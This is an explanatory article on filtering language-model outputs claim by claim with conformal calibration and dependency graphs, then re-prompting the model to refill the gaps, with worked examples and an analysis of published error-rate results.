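# Re-prompting language models with their own filtered outputs, and what it does to error rates

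## What the procedure is and how its errors are counted

Re-prompting a language model with its own filtered output is a method for reducing errors or harmful content in what the model writes. The model answers a prompt, a filter removes the parts it flags as bad, and the remaining text goes back to the model with the original prompt so that it can rewrite the missing parts. This changes the prompt but not the model's weights.

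A small arithmetic problem is enough to follow the steps. A library buys 14 boxes of bookmarks at 2 dollars a box, with 12 bookmarks in each box. It gives 5 bookmarks to each of 23 pupils and sells all the others for 1 dollar apiece. How much profit does it make? Suppose that a model answers as follows:

1. The library has 14 × 12 = 168 bookmarks.
2. The pupils receive 23 × 5 = 115 of them.
3. That leaves 168 − 115 = 43 to sell.
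4. The boxes cost 14 × 2 = 28 dollars.
5. Sales bring in 43 dollars, so the profit is 43 − 28 = 15 dollars.

Step 3 contains an error. The library has 53 bookmarks left to sell, not 43, and its profit is 25 dollars. Step 4 doesn't use step 3 and is correct. Step 5 subtracts correctly but starts from 43, so its answer is wrong.

### One round of the loop

Before the filter can remove anything, a person or a program has to split the answer into claims. A claim is the smallest part of an output that the filter judges, keeps or removes on its own. Here each step can serve as one claim, though a finer split would divide step 5 into a statement about sales and a statement about profit. No rule determines how fine the split should be. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the procedure so far in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. They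 define a claim as an atomic proposition, decline to formalise its boundaries further, and use a language model to split the answers.

The filter decides which claims stay. It can be a person with a calculator, a model that scores each claim, a software test or a proof checker. A filter that uses scores needs a threshold, which conformal calibration can set from labelled examples. A good filter would remove steps 3 and 5 here. Step 5 has to go because it rests on step 3, so the filter needs a dependency graph, which records which claims rest on which. The retained text is then steps 1, 2 and 4, and claim retention, the share of the original claims that are kept, is three in five.

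Filters make mistakes of two kinds. Suppose that a worse one removes steps 2 and 3 and keeps step 5. It has caught one of the two false claims, so its detection rate *d* is 1/2 and its miss rate, 1 − *d*, is also 1/2. It has thrown away one of the three true claims, which gives a false-alarm rate *f* of 1/3. (Over one answer these fractions mean little; *d* and *f* describe a filter's record over many.)

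The model now receives the retained text with the original question and writes new text, called the refill, for the gaps. With 168, 115 and 28 retained, it has to do one subtraction to find the number of bookmarks for sale and another to find the profit, and it may get them wrong again. The refill error rate *q* is the chance that a newly written claim is wrong, given the text the model writes it from. One pass of filtering and one refill make up a round. The user can stop after one round, as Rubin-Toles and colleagues did, or put the completed answer through the filter again until the filter finds nothing to remove or the budget runs out.

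### What the model receives in the second call

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next. It works from the text in its prompt, so chat programs maintain a conversation by resending the earlier turns. In the second call of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, the prompt contained the question, the retained claims labeled "starter work", and a request to complete the solution. It did not include the removed claims or any notice that a filter had removed something.

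In the library problem, the model therefore gets three correct lines and an instruction to finish. Because the prompt no longer contains the incorrect 43, that number can't mislead the model, but nothing tells the model to avoid it either. If the error came from a consistent weakness in subtraction, the model may well repeat it. To rule that out, a user has to state in the prompt that 43 is wrong, which shows the model the wrong number again.

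### Procedures that resemble it

Sampling a whole new answer discards everything, including the 168 and the 115 that the model got right. It also gives the model five chances to make a mistake, while the refill gives it only two.

Asking the model to criticise and rewrite its whole answer discards nothing. In *SELF-REFINE* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had one model draft an answer, comment on it and revise it, for up to four iterations, with every earlier draft and comment appended to the prompt. In the general scheme that Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) give for such methods in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, each new prompt is the previous prompt plus the previous response. A wrong step therefore stays in the prompt, whether or not a comment identifies it. Often no comment did. Madaan and colleagues report that ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything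 looked good, and Self-Refine raised GPT-4's maths score only from 92.9% to 93.1%. When an outside source could tell the model that its answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points. This suggests that the method lacked error detection, which the loop studied here assigns to a separate filter.

Re-prompting also differs from training a model on its own filtered outputs, which changes the weights. Both procedures have been called "bootstrapping". Rubin-Toles and colleagues use the word for their re-prompting step, while harsimony (2022), in *Bootstrapping Language Models*, uses it for a cycle in which a model writes short stories, a filter picks out the good ones, and the model trains on them.

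### Errors per claim and errors per answer

The claim-level error rate is the share of claims that are wrong. The answer-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one wrong claim. If an answer has *n* claims and each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the answer contains an error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This grows quickly with length:

| Claim-level error rate | 5 claims | 10 claims | 50 claims |
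|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 78% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% |

A method that cuts the claim-level error rate from 20% to 3% removes most of the false statements, but about one in four ten-claim answers still contains an error. Reducing the answer-level rate to 5% at that length would require a claim-level rate of about 0.5%.

Errors in real answers are not independent. In the library answer, for example, step 5 is false because step 3 is false. When errors cluster, the same number of wrong claims is spread over fewer answers. With ten claims per answer and a claim-level error rate of 3%, the answer-level rate can range from 3%, if every claim in the bad answers is wrong, to 30%, if no answer has more than one error. The 26% in the table is near the upper end of that range.

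Inherited errors also make the claim-level rate depend on how claims are judged. If each claim is judged on its own, two of the library answer's five claims are false, which is 40%. Rubin-Toles and colleagues' annotators, however, judged each claim as if the claims it rests on were true. By that standard, step 5 passes and the rate is 20%. The answer as a whole counts as wrong either way, which is one reason to prefer the answer-level rate for chains of reasoning.

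Published work sometimes reports error rates both per claim and per answer. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, filtered answers that models had written from retrieved Wikipedia passages. At the strictest setting, with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries), 3.7% of the surviving claims were unsupported, and 8.5% of the answers with any text left contained at least one unsupported claim. The gap is modest, presumably because strict filtering leaves few claims in each answer. "Unsupported" is a wider category than "false" because it includes claims that are irrelevant or that nobody could verify.

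### Why completeness belongs beside the error rate

An answer usually counts as a success if every claim left after filtering is correct. An empty answer therefore counts as a success, and a filter can reach any target by deleting enough claims. In Rehman and Yeh's experiment, 65.33% of GPT-6 Luna's unfiltered answers on Natural Questions were fully supported. At the strictest filter setting, 89.14% of non-empty answers were fully supported, but only 17.23% of questions still had a non-empty answer. Out of a hundred questions, about 83 got a blank, 15 got a fully supported answer and 2 got a flawed one. Counting the blanks as successes gives a 98% success rate, even though the number of questions with a fully supported answer fell from 65 to 15. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the experiment used only 60 questions, repeatedly divided into calibration and test halves, and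 the same model wrote and judged the claims.

An earlier experiment had similar results. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) raised the share of fully supported responses to between 95.80% and 97.20% across six combinations of model and dataset, counting blank responses as supported. Between 9.70% and 51.40% of the responses still had any text in them.

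*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that expose this. The non-empty rate is the share of outputs that keep at least one claim, and non-vacuous factuality is the share of those outputs in which every claim is correct. Sufficient correctness is stricter and requires the output to hold enough correct information for a reader to recover the answer. The retained steps 1, 2 and 4 of the library problem would arguably pass, because a reader can get the profit from them with two subtractions, even though they never state it. If the filter had also removed step 2, the reader would have to go back to the question.

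As Chen and colleagues point out, filtering can only remove claims. The refill is meant to restore missing content, which is often needed. Rubin-Toles and colleagues set the target error level α, the highest probability of an error in the retained text that the user accepts, to 0.1. At that level, 64% of the error-free filtered outputs contained a correct final answer, and the other 36% did not answer the question. A fair test of the loop therefore compares the complete first answer with the complete refilled one. It also reports how many refilled answers reach a conclusion, because a model can avoid errors by leaving its answer unfinished. Rubin-Toles and colleagues scored the refilled answer as correct only if all its new claims and reasoning were correct.

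### Why the baseline needs the same number of calls

The loop calls the model at least twice, and usually more often when the filter's own calls are included. Extra calls improve accuracy even without filtering. The simplest way to use them is self-consistency, which asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most frequent final answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) reports that this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 70.1% with one sample to 80.9% with sixteen. A more elaborate method that generated sixteen times as much text and gained ten points over a single answer would therefore be no improvement on self-consistency.

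Self-Refine with three rounds requires seven model calls, while a plain answer requires one. Mirzaei compared Self-Refine and six other methods with self-consistency (repeated sampling) at the same number of generated tokens, on two mathematics benchmarks and open models of up to 7 billion parameters. No method did reliably better than self-consistency in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did reliably worse. On word problems with the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine scored 88.7%, the same as a single ordinary chain of reasoning that used about a fifth of the tokens. Self-consistency scored 92.3% with as many tokens as Self-Refine. These models are small by the standards of 2026, and none of the seven methods deletes wrong claims before the model continues, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the filtered loop would also do worse.

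Parallel sampling does not always beat self-correction at an equal budget. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a model trained to self-correct, with a budget of 32 solutions per problem. Accuracy rose by 7.4% when the whole budget was used for parallel samples, and by 10.5% when the model produced half as many samples and corrected each one once.

The choice of baseline can matter even when the baseline uses only one call. Averaged over several models in the benchmark of Tie and colleagues, Self-Refine raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from 86.46% to 91.74%, but a plain request to reason step by step reached 91.96%. On harder competition problems, Self-Refine still beat the standard prompt, while the step-by-step request did worse than it.

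The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) recommends two baselines, self-consistency and generate-and-rank. In generate-and-rank, a scorer picks the best of several complete answers. This seems the more demanding baseline for the filtered loop. A filter often adds information that the model lacks, from a person or a proof checker, so a baseline without the same filter has a disadvantage unrelated to re-prompting.

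Rubin-Toles and colleagues compared their refilled answers with a single first answer and found that the error rate fell from 28% to as low as 10%. Their filter used eight model queries per question before the refill began. It already used five alternative answers to the same question to score the claims, and a majority vote over those five would have been a stronger baseline without requiring any more generation.

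## Deciding which parts of an output to keep

A score-based filter splits the answer into claims, scores each one and removes those that score badly. For a chain of reasoning, it must also account for which claims depend on which others.

### Splitting the answer

A language model usually splits the output into claims. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) had GPT-5-mini solve 202 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Its solutions averaged 7.3 claims each, compared with 4.0 for answers in FELM, a benchmark that mixes word problems, science and general knowledge.

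The step that splits an output into claims can fail before any claim is judged. Rehman and Yeh's multi-hop retrieval program repeated the request up to three times when it could not parse the model's output as a list of claims. Even a correctly formatted list can divide the answer badly, in which case the scores and labels apply to the wrong units.

The method also needs answers that contain several claims. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) points out that dropping claims suits long outputs but not short answers to factual questions. An answer such as "Canberra" is a single claim, so the filter can only keep it or return a blank. Refilling that blank is just a second attempt at the question.

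### Scoring each claim

A filter can score a claim by its agreement with other answers, its support in a reference text, or a model's stated confidence in it.

Scoring claims by agreement between a model's answers requires no outside information. Rubin-Toles and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each question five more times, with random sampling so that the answers would vary. They then used another query to mark whether each alternative answer supported a claim, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. The more often a claim appeared in the alternatives, the higher its confidence score.

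The agreement score measures how often the model makes a claim, which is only a proxy for whether the claim is true. If the model makes the same mistake in most of its answers, the wrong claim scores well. A correct claim can also score badly if the model rarely makes it. Hittesdorf and colleagues describe a solution of twelve correct claims that uses Vieta's formulas, a shortcut for finding the sum of an equation's roots without solving it. The model rarely used the formulas in its other answers, so key steps got an agreement score of zero, and the filter removed all twelve claims.

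Entailment scores come from a small classifier that predicts whether one text supports another. Chen and colleagues tested them on FActScore, a set of requests for short biographies, using each person's Wikipedia page as the reference. A classifier with 184 million parameters matched or beat the confidence ratings of much larger language models. By their estimates, it uses about a thirtieth of the computation per token of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, although they describe the saving as more than a hundredfold. The drawback is that the classifier needs a reference text. Individual competition problems in MATH don't have encyclopedia pages, so they had GPT-5-nano write the background knowledge for each one.

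A model's stated confidence is the easiest score to obtain, but its quality depends on how the user asks for it. Chen and colleagues got better filtering from numbers between 0 and 1 than from yes-or-no verdicts, and better still from averaging five ratings. Asking the model to reason first, or to highlight its evidence, did not reliably improve the results. Using a larger scorer didn't either. In the Qwen3 family of open models, the version with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 32 billion. A small model can therefore do the scoring in every round, which reduces the compute the loop needs.

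Rehman and Yeh use a different score for answers that a model writes from retrieved passages. For each claim, they multiply each passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, and take the highest product. This rewards closeness of subject matter, so a false claim can score well. For example, a sentence with the wrong date can be very similar to the passage that gives the right one.

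### Setting the threshold

To filter claims by their confidence scores, the user needs a threshold. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method most later filters rely on. It starts with a set of answers whose claims people have labelled as correct or wrong. For each answer, the user finds the highest confidence of any wrong claim. That number is the answer's calibration score, because removing every claim at or below it would have removed every error. An answer without errors needs no threshold, so its score is minus infinity.

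Suppose there are *n* = 50 labelled answers and the target error level α is 0.10. The user sorts the calibration scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Since 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, the threshold is the 46th smallest score. In a new answer, the filter keeps only claims with confidence above the threshold.

The justification is a counting argument. The new answer also has a calibration score, which is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, this score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The threshold removes every wrong claim if the score is in places 1 to 46 and lets at least one through if it is in places 47 to 51. The retained text is therefore free of errors with probability 46/51, or about 0.902. Rounding up adds at most one place, so in general the probability lies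 between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). For 50 examples and α = 0.10, those bounds are 0.90 and about 0.92.

| Labelled answers | α | Score used as threshold | Chance that retained text is error-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 28th smallest | 90.3% |
| 30 | 0.05 | 30th smallest (the largest) | 96.8% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 46th smallest | 90.2% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 49th smallest | 96.1% |
| 50 | 0.01 | none; the filter removes everything | 100% |

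With 30 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the highest-scoring wrong claim in the set determines the threshold for every later question. With 50 examples and α = 0.01, the threshold would have to be the 51st of 50 scores, which doesn't exist, so the method can guarantee that error level only by returning a blank output. A user who wants an error level below 1/(*n* + 1) has to label more answers.

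Correct answers contribute little to the threshold. If 28% of first answers contain an error, as in the re-prompting experiment of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, about 36 of the 50 calibration scores are minus infinity. The 46th smallest score is then the tenth smallest of the remaining 14. A more accurate model produces fewer flawed answers, so placing the threshold with the same precision requires a larger labelled set. Hittesdorf and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, whose solutions were entirely correct for 81.2% of the problems. At α = 0.02 and below, their filter removed every claim, which they attribute to the small number of flawed calibration examples.

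### What the guarantee assumes

The lower bound, 1 − α, depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new question with any of the labelled ones would not change the probability of the data. The upper bound also requires that no two calibration scores are equal. Scoring by agreement with five alternatives produces many ties, which the user can break by adding a tiny random number to each score.

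Both bounds describe an average over questions. Suppose four-fifths of the questions are easy and the rest are hard, and the filtered text is error-free for 97% of the easy ones and 62% of the hard ones. The average is 90%, and the filter has met its target, but a user with a hard question has a 38% chance of an error. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that reliability can vary in this way across groups of questions.

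The probability is also an average over the calibration sets the user might have drawn. Across sets of 50, the true rate varies around 90.2% with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. A user could therefore have a filter with a true rate of 86% and be unable to tell from the calibration data.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when exchangeability fails. They had open models write the answers and compared calibrating the filter on 50 examples from the same model with calibrating it on 50 labelled examples written by GPT-4. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of error-free outputs from Qwen3-4B fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics and at strict targets. With some entailment scores, the share stayed at or above the target, but only because the filter discarded many more correct claims, and the results differed when another model wrote the answers.

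The experimenters also replaced some of the correct claims in the test answers with distractors, which were false claims written by GPT-5-nano that it then judged it might have produced itself. As the proportion of distractors rose from none to half, the share of error-free outputs dropped sharply. Adding distractors to the calibration set brought this share back to the target only if there were enough of them. When a quarter of the test claims were distractors, the share stayed far below the target if a tenth of the calibration claims were distractors. It recovered if a quarter or a half were, but many more outputs were blank.

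In repeated rounds, a threshold calibrated on first answers carries no guarantee for refilled text, because the model writes that text from a different prompt, with vetted claims already in place. To get a guarantee, the user would have to label refilled answers too.

### Why separate scoring fails for reasoning

Mohri and Hashimoto judge each claim on its own. This is reasonable for a biography, where a person's birthplace doesn't depend on their profession. They report that the method could guarantee 80–90% correctness on biographies, factual questions and MATH while keeping most of the original output. But a mathematical text can pass their test and still be hard to follow.

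Rubin-Toles and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about a straight line. The points (2, −5), (*a*, −14) and (*a* + 2, −17) lie on the line, and so does (13, *b*). What is *a* + *b*? (The original calls the unknowns p and q.) The model's answer ran, in substance:

1. The last two points in the table give a slope of −3/2.
2. The first two give a slope of −9/(*a* − 2).
3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(*a* − 2).
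4. So *a* = 8.
5. The points (2, −5) and (13, *b*) give a slope of (*b* + 5)/11.
6. Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (*b* + 5)/11.
7. So *b* = −16.5.
8. So *a* + *b* = −8.5.

Step 7 leaves out the subtraction of 5. The correct value of *b* is −21.5, and the correct answer is −13.5. With α = 0.1, a filter that scored each claim separately removed the wrong claims but also removed step 2. Step 3 stayed, and it sets "these" equal although only one of them is still in the text. Every remaining claim is true, so the output counts as a success under separate scoring, but anyone continuing from it must first work out where −9/(*a* − 2) came from.

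In another example from Rubin-Toles and colleagues, the problem is to find the smallest real *x* at which √((*x* − 3)² − (*x* − 8)²) is defined. Separate scoring kept the setup and the correct final answer, 11/2, but removed the line that leads to it, (2*x* − 11) × 5 ≥ 0. Their proposed filter kept that line and dropped the answer. Separate scoring is better for a reader who only wants the number, but the derivation is arguably more useful to a model that has to complete the text, because only one easy step remains and the text includes the line that step depends on.

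The standard behind their filter is coherent factuality. An ordered list of retained claims is coherently factual if each claim follows from the question, accepted knowledge and the claims before it. They leave "follows" undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a pupil. What counts as accepted knowledge also depends on the question. A solution may usually take it for granted that √2 is irrational, but not when the task is to prove it. The definition doesn't require the text to answer the question. Cutting claims from the end of a coherently factual text always leaves it coherently factual.

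### Filtering with a dependency graph

To apply this standard, the filter uses the dependency graph, which has one node for each claim and an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. In the library problem, arrows run from steps 1 and 2 (the bookmarks bought and given away) to step 3 (the bookmarks left), and from step 3 and step 4 (the cost) to step 5 (the profit). The ancestors of a claim are all the claims it relies on, directly or through other claims, so the ancestors of step 5 are the other four steps.

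An ideal graph would also contain a node for accepted knowledge, with arrows to everything that follows from it, but drawing it requires already knowing which claims are true. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore ask GPT-4o for a weaker graph that shows only what each claim relies on. Their prompt includes a worked example with an algebra mistake and tells the model to draw an arrow even if a step uses an earlier claim wrongly.

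To be valid, the weaker graph must meet two conditions for every set of claims that contains all its members' ancestors. First, if the set is coherently factual in some order, it must be so in every order that follows the arrows. Second, if no order makes the set coherently factual, adding more claims must not make it coherently factual.

The algorithm uses risk scores, where higher risk means lower confidence. Suppose the five steps of the library answer have risks of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6. For each threshold, the filter first selects the claims whose risk is at or below it. It then goes through them in the order of the arrows and removes any claim that is missing an ancestor.

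| Risk threshold | Steps that pass on score | Steps left after the ancestor check | Contains an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0.2 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | no |
| 0.4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | no |
| 0.6 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4 | no |
| 0.8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes |

An answer with *n* claims has at most *n* + 1 such versions, including the empty one. Calibration uses these versions in place of single claims. For each labelled answer, the user records the lowest threshold at which the surviving text contains an error, which here is 0.8. With 50 labelled answers and α = 0.10, the limit is the fifth-lowest of these thresholds. This is the earlier rule with the scale reversed, since the 46th of 50 from one end is the fifth from the other. For a new answer, the user keeps the version with the highest threshold below the limit. If the limit were 0.6, steps 1, 2 and 4 of the library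 answer would remain.

Step 5 is wrong, but its own score passes a threshold of 0.6. The ancestor check removes it because step 3 is missing. Without the graph, this answer would have failed at 0.6 instead of 0.8, and failures at low thresholds lower the limit for every later answer. This helps explain why the stricter standard doesn't have to remove more claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found their filtered texts about as complete as those from separate scoring.

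They also tried a score that averages each claim's risk with the median risk of the claims derived from it, so that a claim is rated less risky when those later claims look sound. A simpler alternative is to filter the claims separately and apply the ancestor check afterwards. That also gives coherent text, but the extra removals come after calibration, so a user who asks for 90% gets a higher rate and fewer claims.

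The lower bound needs only exchangeability. It holds even with a poor graph, because the calibration labels apply to the text that survives filtering. A poor graph can still reduce the number of claims kept. The upper bound also requires valid graphs and at least one error in every unfiltered answer, but it still holds approximately as long as the model's own error rate is above α.

In practice, a labelling shortcut makes the method less independent of the graph. The number of claim sets that annotators might have to judge can grow exponentially with the number of claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore also had annotators judge each claim once, assuming its ancestors were true, and used the graph to work out the status of each set. On MATH, they checked the result against direct judgments of whole sets, and both bounds held. On FELM, they had only the shortcut labels, and the filter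 slightly missed its target.

### How much text survives

On MATH, the coherent filter of Rubin-Toles and colleagues kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% factuality, and nearly 90% at 85% factuality. At the strictest targets, the filter still kept at least 40% when it used the score that accounts for derived claims. These results are good for re-prompting, since the model would usually receive most of its solution back.

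The results depend on the quality of the graphs. The first ten graphs that GPT-4o drew all met the conditions for validity, and they differed from a hand-drawn ideal graph by 1.8 edits on average. Of the first ten from Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, four were valid, and the average distance was 10.7 edits. Ten graphs is a small sample, and ten valid out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 75%. GPT-4o also struggled with long answers that contained many claims, where a user would most want help. On ten problems, its graphs were more useful for filtering than the ideal ones because it also drew arrows between wrong claims. With these arrows, a false step can be kept only if the false step it came from is kept too.

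A user without a good graph could assume that each claim relies on all the claims before it. The filter then cuts the answer at the first claim it rejects. On MATH, this kept fewer claims than the model-drawn graphs for most targets, though it did better on FELM, where the reasoning seems more linear. The same assumption was used when Llama produced a graph with a loop.

Graphs didn't work for biographies. The ones obtained for FActScore were nonsensical and contained loops, presumably because the facts in a biography don't derive from one another. Scoring each fact separately is the better choice there.

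Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested whether coherent text makes the next reader's job easier, using models as readers. They took cases where separate and coherent filtering had produced different texts, neither of them blank, and where either both texts contained a false claim or neither did. They then asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B whether each text contained an error. On GPT-4's solutions, GPT-4o misjudged 37% of the separately filtered texts and 19% of the coherent ones. Most of the difference came from false alarms, which fell from 32% to 17%. The coherent texts also did better in the other three pairings of writer and judge, by 4 to 12 points. No human readers took part, but the next reader in a re-prompting loop is also a model.

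Later work is less encouraging about retention. In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the same coherent filter on a question-answering set. It kept 17% of the claims on average, and for a substantial share of the questions it kept none. This is only one dataset, but the filter can cause such losses wherever claims depend on each other, because removing a claim also removes those that depend on it. Suppose a chain has seven correct claims, and each independently has a 0.9 probability of passing on its own score. The last claim survives only if all seven pass, which happens 48% of the time, and on average the filter keeps 67% of the chain. If the first claim fails, the filter removes the whole chain. Unnecessary arrows make these losses worse, and a set of factual questions may well produce many of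 them, as the biographies did.

Their own method checks the risk while the model is writing and stops when it gets too high. They also propose a different calibration target, which is to keep *all* the correct claims with probability 1 − α and accept that some wrong ones will stay. The model then wouldn't have to rewrite correct work, but this would also put known risks back into the prompt.

Better scores recover some of the lost text. Hittesdorf and colleagues found that agreement scores can make the coherent filter remove up to 60% of the correct claims when α is below 0.1. They replaced these scores with a weighted combination of 30 features, including agreement, consistency with earlier claims and position in the graph. They chose the weights by training on a smoothed version of the whole filter to maximize the number of correct claims kept. They then used the learned score in the original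 filter, so the guarantee still applies. Of the twelve claims in the Vieta's formulas example, the filter kept nine with the new score.

The largest gain on MATH was 141%, at α = 0.03, but this only raised the number of claims kept from 0.73 to 1.76 per problem, out of an average of 7.3. The model would still have to rewrite three-quarters of the solution. On FELM the gains were smaller, and plain agreement kept more claims for α between 0.06 and 0.08. An ordinary classifier, trained on the same features to label claims accurately, kept almost nothing at strict targets. This makes sense because a few wrong claims with high confidence set the calibration threshold, however accurate the classifier is on the rest.

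Filters for answers based on retrieved text face the same trade-off. The results of Rehman and Yeh for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from several documents, show how steep the last part of the curve is:

| Target | Claims kept | Answers with any text left | Fully supported, of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 81.4% |
| 80% | 92.6% | 97.7% | 82.7% |
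| 90% | 62.3% | 79.6% | 88.8% |
| 92.5% | 49.1% | 67.3% | 91.5% |
| 95% | 23.6% | 36.5% | 95.2% |

The 80% target changes little, since the unfiltered answers already met it. Raising the target from 92.5% to 95% halves the number of claims kept. With 30 calibration examples, this moves the threshold from the second-highest score to the highest, so part of the loss probably comes from the small calibration set and not from the target.

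Even the text that filtering keeps can be unreliable. In Rehman and Yeh's earlier multi-hop experiment, only 9.7% of GPT-4o-mini's answers on Natural Questions had any text left at the 95% target, and 28% of those still contained an unsupported claim. A re-prompting loop would give the model those claims to build on.

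## Asking the model to complete the filtered text

After filtering, the model has to turn the remaining text into a full answer. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested this step on GPT-4's answers to MATH problems, which they filtered with their coherent filter and also by scoring each claim separately. They then gave the model the question, the retained claims and the instruction "Please fill in the starter work to provide a complete answer to the question". They ran these calls at temperature zero, where a model gives almost the same output each time it gets the same prompt.

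A completed answer counted as correct only if all its new claims and reasoning were correct, so a correct final number reached by a faulty step was an error. These are the shares of answers with errors:

| α | First answer | Refilled after coherent filtering | Refilled after separate filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 28% | 10.88% | 16.56% |
| 0.15 | 28% | 14% | 18.84% |

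The refilled answers had fewer errors than the first answers in all six cases, and coherent text gave the better result at each α. These are net changes, so a fall from 28% to 10% means that the model repaired at least 18 of every 28 flawed answers, and more if it also introduced errors into correct ones.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues don't state how many questions they used. Their calibration set had 50 examples, and 28%, 26%, 14% and 10% are all whole numbers of answers out of 50. The other three figures aren't, so they may be averages over several runs. If there were 50 questions, the fall from 28% to 10% is nine answers, with a rough 95% interval of 3 to 33 percentage points. This interval treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both sets are for the same questions, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. The gaps between the two filters would be two or three answers at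 α = 0.10 and 0.15, which could easily be chance, and eight answers at α = 0.05.

### Why the strictest target had opposite effects

The strictest target, α = 0.05, gave the lowest error rate with coherent text and the highest with separately filtered text. Rubin-Toles and colleagues suggest that coherent text is easier to parse and build on. This is a conjecture, though it fits their finding that other models judge coherent text more accurately. It could explain why coherent text did better throughout, but not why the gap was so much wider at the strictest target.

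Some arithmetic helps here. With 50 calibration answers, a filter that meets its target exactly should leave an error in about 3.9%, 9.8% and 13.7% of the retained texts at the three values of α. Suppose that all these errors survive the refill. Subtracting them from the published rates leaves the answers that went wrong only because of something new the model wrote. Per hundred questions, that gives:

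| α | Errors left by the filter | New errors, coherent text | New errors, separately filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.1 |
| 0.10 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| 0.15 | 13.7 | 0.3 | 5.1 |

A stricter filter leaves fewer old errors but gives the model more to write. Lowering α from 0.15 to 0.05 removes about ten old errors per hundred questions with either filter. The model adds about six new errors when it completes coherent text, so the total falls by four, but it adds 17 when it completes separately filtered text, so the total rises by seven.

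The assumption behind this table is probably too simple. At α = 0.10, the coherent filter would have removed every error from about 18 of the 28 flawed answers. GPT-4 had failed on all 18 questions at the first attempt, yet the table allows for only about one new error. The model may have corrected some errors that the filter missed. Whoever graded the answers may also have checked the new claims and overlooked mistakes in the old ones, since the published scoring rule is ambiguous on this point. Chance could also account for part of the low error count.

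Separately filtered text may have led to so many new errors at α = 0.05 because hardly any text was left. If the filter removes everything, the second call mostly repeats the original question, and at temperature zero GPT-4 should make roughly the same mistakes as before. The error rate of 26%, close to the original 28%, is consistent with nearly empty starter work. Strict targets left almost no text in some of Rehman and Yeh's experiments. However, Mohri and Hashimoto kept most of the original output at targets of 80–90% with separate scoring, so the amount of text kept would have to drop abruptly at 95%. Alternatively, the filter may have kept many claims but removed the steps connecting them.

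Counting the claims in each prompt would help decide between these explanations, but Rubin-Toles and colleagues don't report that count for this test. The advantage of the strictest target for coherent text is itself doubtful, because the difference between 10% and 10.88% is less than half an answer in 50.

### What the missing controls leave open

The experiment changed several things at once, any of which could have reduced errors. The second call used a new prompt, came after much more computation, and started from text that contained only claims that had passed a filter.

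One useful control would be to send back the complete, unfiltered answer with the same request, which would measure the benefit of a second call when nothing has been deleted. Another would be to ask the original question again with random sampling, to see how often GPT-4 recovers by starting over. A third would be to delete the same number of claims at random, to test whether it matters which claims are deleted. The comparison between the two filters partly covers this last point. Both filters worked on answers to the same questions and the request was identical, so the large gap at α = 0.05 suggests that the choice of retained claims matters.

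The most important missing control is a majority vote over the five alternative answers that the filter used. If most of them contradicted a claim, the filter was likely to remove it, and the model could then write the majority's version in its place. The loop may therefore have been an indirect majority vote. If the vote alone also had an error rate near 10%, the refill would have produced a written solution without improving on the vote's accuracy.

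The refill also had less to correct than the results suggest, because many of the filtered texts already contained the final answer. One MATH problem asks for the sum of the possible values of *x* if (2*x* + 5)(*x* − 3) = 14. Both filters kept the correct answer, 1/2, and separate filtering removed only the line that expands the brackets. In another problem, an investment grows from $1,000 to $1,225 in three years. Both filtered texts end with the correct interest rate, 7%, and the separately filtered one lacks only the compound interest formula and the definition of its symbol for the number of compounding periods per year. Completing texts like these can make the solution easier to follow, but the final answer is already right.

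At α = 0.10, about 90 in 100 filtered texts should be free of errors, and 64% of those, or about 58, had the correct final answer. GPT-4 had originally answered 72 in 100 questions correctly, so the filter must have removed the conclusion from at least 14 correct solutions. The refill had to restore those conclusions before it could show any gain. The published rates combine this restoration, which only recovers what the filter removed, with the repair of wrong answers.

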